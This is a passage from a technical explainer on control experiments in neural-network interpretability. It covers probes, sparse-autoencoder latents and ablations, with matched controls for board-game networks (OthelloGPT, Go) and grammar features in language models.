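- "A1 can flank along the diagonal" as a control for "A1 is legal". If the diagonal accounts for 30% of the legal positions, as in the constructed example, the feature has an F1 of 1 on the control and 0.46 on the rule. A researcher could mistake this for a feature that follows a correlate, although the control is one case of the rule.
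- The contents of A1, B2 and C3 as three controls held constant together. Among positions that agree on all three squares, the pattern "A1 empty, B2 yours, C3 mine" either always holds or never does, so the feature has nothing left to detect.

Holding one condition constant is legitimate if the others can still vary, as in the comparison of flanking and non-flanking squares among adjacent squares.

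### A fair control for one line

The fair control for a line pattern is an equally common pattern on the same squares that does not flank. The next table shows whether five possible features would be active on the flanking pattern and on three controls. In every position, A1 is empty and a move there flanks nothing along its row or column. None of the controls can flank along this diagonal, whatever is on D4 and the squares beyond it.

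| Feature is active when A1 is empty and | B2 yours, C3 mine (flanks) | B2 mine, C3 yours | B2 yours, C3 empty | B2 mine, C3 mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 is yours and C3 is mine | Yes | No | No | No |
| B2 is yours | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C3 is mine | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B2 and C3 are both occupied | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B2 and C3 hold different colours | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Swapping the two colours is the most obvious control because it keeps the same squares occupied and the same number of discs of each colour. Features for "B2 is yours" and "C3 is mine" both pass that test, but the other two controls detect them.

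The four patterns will not be equally common in ordinary games. For example, C3 is more likely to be empty early in the game. The researcher can therefore generate random games and draw the same number of positions for each pattern at each move number. Suppose that this gives 200 positions per pattern, and that a feature is active on 190 of the flanking positions and on 6, 150 and 4 positions in the three controls. The feature is active on 95% of the flanking positions and only 27% of all the control positions, but it mostly tracks whether B2 is yours, because it is active on 75% of the positions in the second control.

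Positions where A1 is legal only along the row also test how much of the rule the feature covers. A feature for "A1 is legal" should be active in these positions, while a feature for the diagonal should be inactive. Either result is consistent with the feature being connected to flanking.

### When a set of features represents the rule

If a set of case features represents a rule, at least one of them should be active whenever the rule holds in new games, including in rare cases such as long runs. The 2024 figures of 75.2% and 90.6% come fairly close to full coverage for OthelloGPT. But they count all patterns equally, so they don't measure what share of the legal moves in actual games the detectors cover.

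High coverage of a rule's cases is weaker evidence for the rule if the network also has detectors for many arbitrary patterns. OthelloGPT has 6,144 neurons in layers 4 to 6, and a researcher could combine them with OR to cover many properties unrelated to legal moves. A matched control for the whole set of detectors would repeat the search on patterns that do not flank, such as "A1 empty, B2 yours, C3 empty", with the same number of conditions and similar frequencies. If the network had equally good detectors for those, the coverage of flanking patterns would be evidence that it detects local patterns in general. Neither study of OthelloGPT reports this comparison.

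The features should also contribute to the same decision, because features that detect similar patterns can affect it in opposite ways. The 2024 researchers found neurons in the last layer of OthelloGPT that detect flanking patterns, as some neurons in layers 3 to 6 do. Removing the last-layer neurons raised the probability of the legal move by 15% on average, whereas removing the detectors in layers 3 to 6 lowered it by 1.5%. The last-layer neurons seem to lower the probability, perhaps because the network was trained on random play and has to spread its predictions evenly over all legal moves.

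The small OthelloGPT for the 6×6 board provides some evidence of how a network combines the cases of a rule. One feature is active on boards where A1 is legal, whichever line makes it legal. Its strongest inputs include a feature for flanking along the row and one for flanking along the column, while features for an occupied A1 have negative connections to it. These connections come from the network's weights, and no one has yet confirmed them by intervention. If interventions do confirm them, "A1 is legal" would be a reasonable description of that feature, and the features feeding into it would be parts of the same computation.

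This would still be a rule for one square. To represent flanking in general, the network would also need detectors that work alike across squares, or that at least cover cases it did not learn one by one. One test would be to remove from the training data every game in which a particular rare pattern makes a move legal, retrain the network, and then present that pattern. A network with a general rule should accept the move, whereas one with independent detectors would have no detector for the pattern. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports the narrower claim that OthelloGPT detects flanking case by case, for most of the patterns on the board.

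## Frequency and word controls in language probing

A feature in a language model may seem to encode a rule of grammar when it only tracks words that usually occur where the rule applies. Researchers test for this with word controls, either comparing a term with other words of similar frequency or changing the words of a sentence while keeping its grammar. One study used word controls on networks that play Go.

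### Go commentary and 60 control words

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 9,524 games on full-size 19×19 boards, with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. They ran the positions through two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one trained by reinforcement learning. They then fitted linear probes to every layer to predict three kinds of label:

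- Board patterns. Code checks whether the position contains a cut, an eye, a ladder or a wall. A wall, for example, is a line of at least four stones of one colour.
- Go terms. The label records whether the reviewer's comment contains a given term, for the 30 most common terms.
- Control words. The label records whether the comment contains a given ordinary word. Thirty of these are the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "move". Another 30, such as "answer" and "save", have about the same frequencies as the Go terms.

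The table gives AUROC at the best layer.

| Label | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|
| Board patterns, average of 4 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms, average of 30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (an attack on a corner approach) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Joseki" (fixed local sequences of moves) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| "Fuseki" (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "Up" (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
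| "Opponents" (the highest-scoring control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

As a group, the Go terms were easier to predict than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). Tomlin and colleagues used a paired test but do not explain how they paired 30 terms with 60 control words, and they give no average for the control words. They divided the control words into function words and content words and found roughly similar scores for both, although a few content words stood out.

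The evidence is weaker for single terms. In the reinforcement network, only "pincer" scores higher than the control word "opponents". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such control words are predictable because they correlate with Go concepts. If so, "opponents" is a poor control, because a control word should be connected with the position only through properties that the researcher has matched.

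Frequency matching also doesn't control for the stage of the game. "Fuseki" means the opening, and pincers and joseki are most common early in the game. A probe could therefore predict all three words fairly well by estimating how many stones are on the board. A control word that is equally common but spread evenly over the game would not reveal this shortcut. A control word that reviewers use mainly in the endgame would score high for a reason unrelated to its meaning.

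Some evidence suggests that the stage of the game is not the whole explanation. Most terms were easiest to predict from the middle or late layers, but a term that depended only on the stage should be just as predictable from the input, because a linear probe can count stones on the raw board. A researcher could measure how much the stage contributes to a term's score by shuffling the labels among positions at the same move number.

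Low scores are also hard to interpret, because reviewers often discuss moves that did not happen and leave out what every player can see. "Eye" scores only 0.67 and 0.73, but this is weak evidence that the networks fail to represent eyes. The list also includes "me", a Japanese word for eye, but in English comments "me" is presumably the pronoun most of the time.

### A noun between the subject and its verb

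Grammatical rules also have correlates. An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The nearest noun before the verb is often the subject and usually has the same number as the subject, so a network could do well by matching the verb to that noun. This would produce the wrong verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", because "cabinet" is singular and the subject is plural. Linguists call the misleading noun an agreement attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) use such sentences in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. The sentences correspond to discordant positions in a board game.

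The network in this study was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Linzen and colleagues trained it on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It made errors in only 0.83% of test sentences, but a version that received nothing except the common nouns made errors in only 4.2%. Around 95% of cases therefore require no knowledge of sentence structure, and overall accuracy says little about whether the network has learned the rule. The harder cases are more informative:

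| Last noun between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Opposite number | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The matched control here is the set of sentences whose intervening noun has the same number as the subject. These sentences also contain an extra noun, so its presence cannot explain the jump in the last row. A network that always followed the nearest noun would be wrong in every sentence of that row, and the version that received only common nouns was wrong in 46.4% of them. The full network evidently uses more than the order of the nouns, although the nearest noun still influences it.

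These sentences control only for the number of the intervening noun. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose the plural verb because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not.

### Nonsense sentences

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed such clues by making the sentences meaningless. They replaced every noun, verb, adjective and other content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, but kept the function words. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine nonsense versions of each sentence. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word passed an item if it gave the correct form of the final word a higher probability than the form with the wrong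 number.

The table also includes a baseline that always picks whichever form is more common in the training text.

| Language | Original sentences | More common form: original → nonsense (%) | LSTM: original → nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 54.6 → 54.1 | 92.1 → 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 65.9 → 42.5 | 81.0 → 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 67.8 → 63.1 | 94.7 → 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 60.2 → 54.0 | 96.1 → 88.8 |

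The LSTM's accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points, so it probably relied on familiar word combinations to some extent, but it kept most of its accuracy without them. Native speakers of Italian lost about as much on the same sentences (94.5% to 88.4%), so a drop of this size is compatible with knowing the rule.

The baseline shows that the nonsense sentences are not perfectly matched to the originals. In English, the correct form was the more common one in 65.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the nonsense ones. A network biased towards common forms would therefore lose accuracy even if it made no use of word combinations. The Italian baseline hardly changes, so the Italian result is the least confounded of the four.

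The English average also combines two opposite results. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% for subjects separated from their verb by an embedded clause, and rose from 67.5% to 82.5% for pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the rise to ambiguity. In "if you have any questions or need", "need" could be a noun or a verb, and their random replacements were less often ambiguous in this way. There were only 41 English originals, and about 25 must have been of the embedded-clause type to produce the reported averages, so neither figure is very precise.

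Both agreement studies mainly concern what a network predicts, but their sentences are also good tests for a candidate number feature. The feature should be active when the subject is plural, whatever the number of the nearest noun, and should stay active when the sentence makes no sense.

### Decodable properties that the network did not need

A probe can find a grammatical property even if the network's task never required it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their control changes the network's training data, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which change the probe's labels:

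1. Choose a property, such as the tense of the main verb.
2. Keep only training pairs in which both sentences have the same value, here the past tense. Tense then cannot help the network with its task.
3. Train one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.
4. Probe both networks for tense, using new sentences in both tenses.

The probes did almost equally well on the two networks. The figures are for one of the four designs tested, and chance is 50%.

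| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Probe accuracy, property held constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

The researchers kept the relevant words in the probe's training and test sets separate, so it could not have memorised which words go with which tense. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When a network of the same design started with random vectors and was trained on all the ordinary pairs, accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Even then, holding tense constant in training made little difference.

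A probe can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task, even when that information varied during training. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though networks with smaller internal vectors retained less information about it. This answers the possible objection that a network trained only on past-tense sentences had no reason to discard information about tense.

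Successfully decoding a property from a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it, even when the probe has found exactly the intended property. A similar experiment in Othello would be to train a network on a variant in which flanking neither affects which moves are legal nor flips any discs, then probe it for flanking. If the probe did as well there as on OthelloGPT, its success on OthelloGPT would not be evidence that the game's rules had led OthelloGPT to encode flanking.

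*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studied sparse-autoencoder latents in Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that more latents mark plural nouns than affect the verb's number when altered. A researcher who picked latents by their correlation with plural nouns would therefore include some that do not influence verb agreement.

### Grammar, probability and plausibility

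Ungrammatical sentences are usually also improbable, so a probe for grammaticality might only track how likely the model finds a sentence. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested this in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe is a single direction, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

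$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

They used minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in what makes one ungrammatical, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". A probe succeeded if it was significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels and beat them by at least five percentage points.

One control is to probe the activations just before the word that breaks the rule. Both sentences in a pair could still turn out to be grammatical at that point, so a probe that succeeded there would have to be using something other than grammaticality. None of the models showed sensitivity there, but all 25 did at the critical word and at the end of the sentence.

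A second control reverses the usual relation between grammar and probability. Li and Kim trained probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth, then tested them on other sentences. A probe that followed probability alone should have failed. The largest fall in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 points, and some models improved. This is strong evidence against probability as the main explanation for the probes' accuracy.

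Plausibility and similar properties are harder to exclude. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded in 55.9% of cases on grammatical test sets and in 11.2% of cases on sets about other properties, such as whether a sentence is plausible, true or easy to picture. Li and Kim conclude that the direction mixes grammaticality with general acceptability, with grammaticality the larger part. Length and shared vocabulary also affected accuracy slightly.

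### Common and rare words

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) control for word frequency by rebuilding the 67 types of minimal pair in BLiMP, a standard grammar benchmark, with words from three frequency bands. Words in the common band occur about 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words, and those in the rarest band about 16 to 160 times. Each type has 1,000 pairs in each band, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

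From the common band to the rarest, the accuracy of seven models without instruction tuning fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Familiar word combinations disappeared almost completely over the same range. The share of related word pairs, such as a verb and its object, that never occur in a large reference corpus rose from 17.7% to 86.3%. Familiar words and combinations therefore contribute little to the average score, but the average hides large differences. The next figures are averages for six of the models:

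| Type of contrast | Accuracy with common words (%) | Change with the rarest words (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Passives (first type) | 79.9 | −14.1 |
| Gender of reflexive pronouns | 97.4 | −7.5 |
| Agreement with a distracting noun in a relative clause | 65.5 | +9.1 |

The passives require information about individual verbs, for example that "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" normally cannot. Agreement does not require this information because it depends on visible endings. White and Arase suggest that common words can even make agreement harder by supplying misleading nouns or combinations.

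People also found some of the sentences with rare words difficult. For contrasts on which the models had declined, three native speakers chose the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. They were also undecided about twice as often with the rarest words. When the researchers asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, scores on these contrasts fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points after the researchers removed sentences without enough human support. Unclear sentences therefore account for part of the decline.

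White and Arase tested the models' output and left internal representations to future work. A candidate agreement feature should be about equally active in all three bands. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) state the general principle that a grammatical feature should follow its contrast when the words change, whereas a feature for particular words need not.

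*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests latents with minimally different sentences. Its 32,000 prompts combine ten templates with 40 subject nouns and 20 distracting nouns, each in the singular and plural. Switching the subject between singular and plural changes the correct verb form. The control switches the distracting noun instead, which changes the text by a similar amount but leaves the correct verb the same. The study uses separate words and templates to select latents and to test them, so a latent that recognised only certain nouns should do badly. It also repeats the selection with random active latents as a comparison.

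### One German word for several grammatical cases

German text provides a control without rewriting, because the same article is used for several combinations of gender and case. "Der" is the masculine article in the nominative (for subjects) and the feminine article in the dative and genitive. If a feature encodes the word rather than a combination of gender and case, it should respond the same way to all these uses.

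Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, examined six models this way. For one combination at a time, they learned a change to the model's weights that would make it prefer another article, such as "die" instead of "der". They also trained on examples of the other combinations, where the article was meant to stay the same. Applying the learned changes often shifted the articles' probabilities in unrelated combinations too, and many of the most affected weights were the same across changes. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than strictly on rules.

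The evidence for memorisation is weaker than the evidence for shared weights. A model could work out gender and case by a general rule and then use the same late components to produce "der" wherever the rule requires it. Changing those components would affect every use of the word. To distinguish this from memorisation, a researcher could test whether features in earlier layers follow gender and case on rare nouns.

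### Exact labels and estimated ones

Code can label board positions exactly, but grammatical labels usually come from annotators or error-prone software. Ravichander and colleagues labelled tense with a parser and simple rules, and their labels agreed with those of the original benchmark for 89% of sentences. If both tenses were equally common and the disagreements evenly divided, a feature that matched one set of labels perfectly would have a phi of only 0.79 with the other. Control words don't have this problem, because code can check exactly whether a text contains "save". Labelling errors can therefore lower a grammatical rule's score without affecting a control word's, which biases the comparison against the rule.

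Word frequency also depends on the corpus. White and Arase took their frequencies from an outside source because they could not count how often each model had seen a word. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) divides test sentences by frequency in each model's own training text, so the same band is not directly comparable between models trained on different texts. A researcher with access to the training text can match sentences by frequency more closely. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) selected control sentences from a model's training data by length and average word frequency, and reached a standardized mean difference of about 0.02 for frequency, well below the usual threshold of 0.10.

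Base rates in board games also depend on the corpus, because a property can be common in human games but rare in random ones. But the training games for OthelloGPT and Karvonen's chess networks are available or easy to generate, so a researcher can count exactly how often each property occurred. For most large language models, outside researchers have to estimate such frequencies.

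## Removing a feature and its matched controls from the network

A feature can pass every word control and still have no effect on the network's predictions. Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by removing it and seeing whether the predictions get worse. This is called ablation. But removing anything can make the predictions worse, because the later layers then receive activations unlike those in training. An ablation therefore needs its own controls. In their experiment on decision-tree neurons, Singh and colleagues removed the same neurons in two kinds of position. Other researchers also remove different parts of the network, chosen to resemble the feature, and compare the damage.

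### A score for damage to one concept

To ablate a sparse-autoencoder latent, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation vector $h$ and let the remaining layers run as usual:

$$h' = h - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activity and $d_i$ is its direction. The researchers then measure how much the loss rises. In a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token.

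*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a specificity score for whether the damage is concentrated on the concept $C$ that the latent seems to encode:

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}]}$$

$\Delta L_C$ is the average rise in loss where the concept occurs, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the average rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference, which the researchers calculate from one difference per text sequence. The ablation supports the latent if $S_f$ is above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. These invented figures show how the score behaves:

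| Latent | Rise in loss at the concept | Rise in loss elsewhere | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| C | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 5.0 |

Removing latent A harms predictions the most, but almost as much elsewhere as where the concept applies. Removing latent B does less harm, mostly where the concept applies. Latent C shows why $\Delta L_C$ has to be positive, since removing this latent improves predictions everywhere, but by less where the concept applies.

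The score measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. With four times as many sequences, the standard error would halve and latent B would score 10, even though its effect would be the same. Researchers should therefore report the two loss increases as well.

A simpler alternative is to divide the damage at the concept by the damage elsewhere. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) does this for networks trained on gene activity in single cells. In one network the median ratio was 2.36 and the highest was 114.5. A ratio that high may only mean the damage elsewhere was close to zero. An earlier version of the score in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* was also a ratio, and one latent scored 1,644.

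### 405 latents and their matched controls

That study trained autoencoders on two layers each of the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It defined a concept narrowly, as a particular next token. For each latent, it found the token most over-represented, relative to its usual frequency, when the latent was active. It then kept the 150 latents in each layer with the strongest over-representation. It used separate articles to train the autoencoders, choose the concepts and test the ablations.

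Each selected latent had three controls from the same autoencoder, with similar firing rates and activation magnitudes but different top tokens. The researchers removed each control and scored the damage on the selected latent's token. The table gives the share of latents that the ablation supported and the results of a positive control to check the test.

| Network and layer | Pairs | Selected latents supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
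|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | – | – |

The overall difference is 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.58. The interval is wide for 405 pairs because it allows for differences between layers and for latents that share a token.

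The control rate of 0.005 is low partly because each set of three controls is scored by majority. With only the first control for each latent, the rate is 0.02 and the difference is 0.43 (0.27 to 0.57). This comparison is fairer because it matches each latent with a single control. A latent with no specific effect would score above 1.96 about 2.5% of the time, so the controls did no better than chance.

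The 405 pairs come from 600 selected latents. The rest were excluded, four because they had no suitable control and 191 because their token was too rare in the test articles. Of the 191, 118 shared the token "send" from the name "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article used to choose the concepts and never in the test articles. The excluded latents had about the same median enrichment as the others, so the exclusion probably did not favour strong latents. If all the excluded latents counted as failures, the ablation would support 0.31 of the 600.

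More than half of the tested latents failed. Either they have no specific effect on their token, or they have one that the test is too insensitive to detect. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also removed the gradient of the token's logit, which is the direction along which small changes in the activations most affect the token's score. Removing this direction should certainly matter. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions but only 40% of the latents, and none of the matched controls. Lack of sensitivity therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the failures in that model, though it may explain some, because a gradient direction probably affects the token more strongly than a single latent does.

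The positive control failed in Pythia-410M. In 93% of cases, removing the gradient direction at layer 8 harmed other predictions more than it harmed the prediction of the token. Ablation still supported 42% of the latents in that layer, so the test can evidently detect some effects there, but the number it misses is unknown.

Activating a latent where it is normally silent helped the network predict the associated token for 65% of the 405 latents, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation. In total, 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Redundancy is one plausible reason some latents failed the ablation but passed the activation test. If two latents both promote a token, removing one may have little effect because the other remains, although activating either one has an effect. But the activation test had no matched controls, so it doesn't show how often an arbitrary latent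 would pass.

Before the first run with controls, the researchers chose their main comparison and committed to withdrawing the claim if the interval included zero. That run gave 0.46 for the selected latents and 0.07 for the controls. They then changed several parts of the procedure, including the definition of a concept and the number of controls. The results for the selected latents were very similar in both versions, so the changes probably did not create the main result.

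### Controls that are active at the same positions

The matched controls in that study have the same overall activity as the selected latents but different top tokens, so they are probably inactive at most of the positions where the study measures damage. Subtracting an inactive latent changes nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an extreme case in a deliberately degraded autoencoder, where 17 of the 22 latents matched to known features had an ablation specificity of exactly zero because they were never active when the feature appeared on its own. A low control rate may therefore partly reflect where the controls are active, not how the network uses them.

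*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. It pairs each latent tied to a single token with five random latents of similar activation magnitude and measures the damage at the same positions. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the single-token latent did more damage in every pair, the advantage was 0.56 to 0.70, depending on the autoencoder. It was 0.27 to 0.43 in the quarter of cases with the weakest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 in the quarter with the strongest. Magnitude therefore affects the size of the advantage but does not fully explain it. The controls had almost no effect on the tokens measured, so a single-token latent could exceed them by doing only slight damage.

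The size of the edit matters when researchers remove many latents at once. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer questions directly and after writing out a chain of thought. They removed the latents that were active at the answer in both cases and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Two of their controls removed only latents that were active when the model answered directly but not after the chain of thought, so these latents were active at the position tested. One control removed the same number of latents, and the other, the norm-matched control, selected latents so that the total vector removed had the same length.

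Both controls had effects close to zero, while removing the shared latents had large effects in most settings. This is good evidence that the size of the edit alone does not explain the damage. On some questions, though, there were too few latents to build a fair control. On the logic dataset LogiQA, Llama-3.1-8B had on average 13.4 shared latents and 4.2 that were active only in the direct case. Shared latents outnumbered these direct-only latents on LogiQA in all five models. The arithmetic dataset GSM8K allows a better comparison because four of the models had more direct-only latents than shared ones. In those four models, removing the shared latents lowered the answer's probability by an average of 0.12 to 0.17 across layers, much less than on the other datasets.

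Activation strength may also explain much of the shared latents' effect. When Wang and colleagues removed an equal number of the strongest latents, whether shared or not, the answer's probability fell only slightly further than when they removed the shared ones.

The same problem arises when researchers edit the input. In their study of brain recordings, Cao and colleagues warn that a latent may respond more strongly to an edit because the edit is larger, not because the latent is sensitive to the property the edit was meant to remove.

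### Matching the layer

The damage from a removal also depends on its location in the network. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The network was given a list of four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to pick the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word, then tested those heads on another 100.

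Huang removed the heads one at a time. On the new examples, removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads in random sets of five. Four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, so a layer-matched control drew other heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Removing one of these control heads lowered the log-probability by 0.051 on average. None of the 1,000 random draws lowered it as much as the selected heads did, and both comparisons gave a p-value of 0.001.

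These results show that the heads matter for copying, but not that their effect is specific to copying. Huang therefore subtracted the damage that removing the same heads did to simple addition. The remainder was 0.139, which means that removing a selected head also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 on average. Random heads equalled or exceeded that remainder often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the remainder shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The evidence for GPT-2 therefore supports a large effect on copying, but not one specific to copying. In a smaller network, DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass this test (0.492, p = 0.001).

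Log-probability showed changes on both tasks that accuracy could miss. GPT-2 answered none of the additions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall, and 99.5% accuracy on the copying task could hide a considerable loss of confidence. Huang also found a programming error in an existing implementation of head ablation. The code zeroed part of the output after the network had mixed the heads together, so it did not remove any individual head. None of the heads that seemed most important under this method were among the top five under the corrected one.

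Controlling for layer depth can eliminate an apparent effect. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed the directions of 17 concepts through the layers of 29 language models. In 341 of 493 cases (69%), removing a concept's direction just after it had stopped rotating from layer to layer was more effective than removing it where the concept was most clearly separated. But the layer just after rotation stops is never earlier than the layer of clearest separation, and is often later. Against control layers at matched depth, the advantage fell to 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

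### Why random directions are a weak comparison

The easiest control for a direction is a random direction in the same layer. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, and in a random vector none of the $d$ entries is special, so the expected squared overlap with any fixed unit vector $v$ is

$$\mathrm{E}[(r \cdot v)^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

Removing a random direction from OthelloGPT's 512-dimensional residual stream takes away about 0.2% of the activation's squared length on average. Removing a direction that tracks adjacency, or almost any other direction the network uses, would easily do more damage than removing a random one.

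Henry found that removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. After excluding cases where removing the concept's direction produced no reduction, Henry compared the remaining 472 and found that it had a larger effect than all ten random directions in every case. The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,552, but Henry does not treat this as an effect size because it grows in proportion to the network's width. Doubling the width halves the expected effect of a random direction and so doubles the ratio, even if the concept's direction is no more important than before.

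A better control uses random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the feature's direction. *Refit the Probe* uses random directions whose variance is within 20% of the probe direction's. In all 32 comparisons, the network lost at most 0.4% of its accuracy above chance when these random directions were removed. The amount of variation removed therefore does not explain why removing some of the probe directions did damage. However, a random direction still mixes many unrelated features, so this control does not help distinguish a rule from a correlated board property. To do that, the control must be a direction or latent that tracks the correlated property.

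### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

*Refit the Probe* shows that removing a trained probe's direction from the activations usually leaves the property in them. Researchers often rerun the network after this removal, but they can't conclude from a drop in performance that the network needed the property, or from the absence of a drop that the property was unnecessary.

Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, so that its activations are $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. If the later layers use the first copy, the network fails even though $y is still available. If they use the second, the network is unaffected even though it may depend completely on $y$.

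The study tested this on small networks of several designs, trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones (parity), the result of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After removing the probe's direction, the researcher trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, a transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, although the new probe still decoded the depth perfectly.

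A better test removes directions until no linear probe can find the property. Iterative nullspace projection does this by training a probe, removing its direction and repeating on what remains. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, erases a property this way and then measures how the network's behaviour changes. Removing many directions can itself damage the network, so the natural control removes the same number of random directions. The table gives some of the results from *Refit the Probe*. A loss of 1 means the network's performance fell to chance.

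| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Brackets, LSTM | 32 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

On the parity and permutation tasks, full erasure suggested that the networks used what the probes found in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which alone might have suggested otherwise. A random control has to remove as many directions as the erasure does, as the bracket results show. The layers have only 128 entries, so removing 100 random directions destroys most of the activation vector. The comparison at 32 directions is more informative, although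 the probe could still read some of the bracket depth after that many were removed.

The exception was Mamba on the parity task, where the four training runs differed widely. In one of them, erasing 23 directions left a new probe at chance, yet the network still solved the task perfectly. The network may have stored the parity in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Erasure was also incomplete in larger pretrained networks, where only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions, so the losses there probably understate the effect of complete erasure.

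Erasing an equal number of random directions controls only for the number of dimensions removed. Kumar and colleagues proved that erasing a rule also tends to erase its correlates, because probes for the rule use them too. If a researcher erased "the player is in check" from a chess network and its play got worse, the cause could be the loss of information about nearby queens.

### Testing a rule feature in a board-game network

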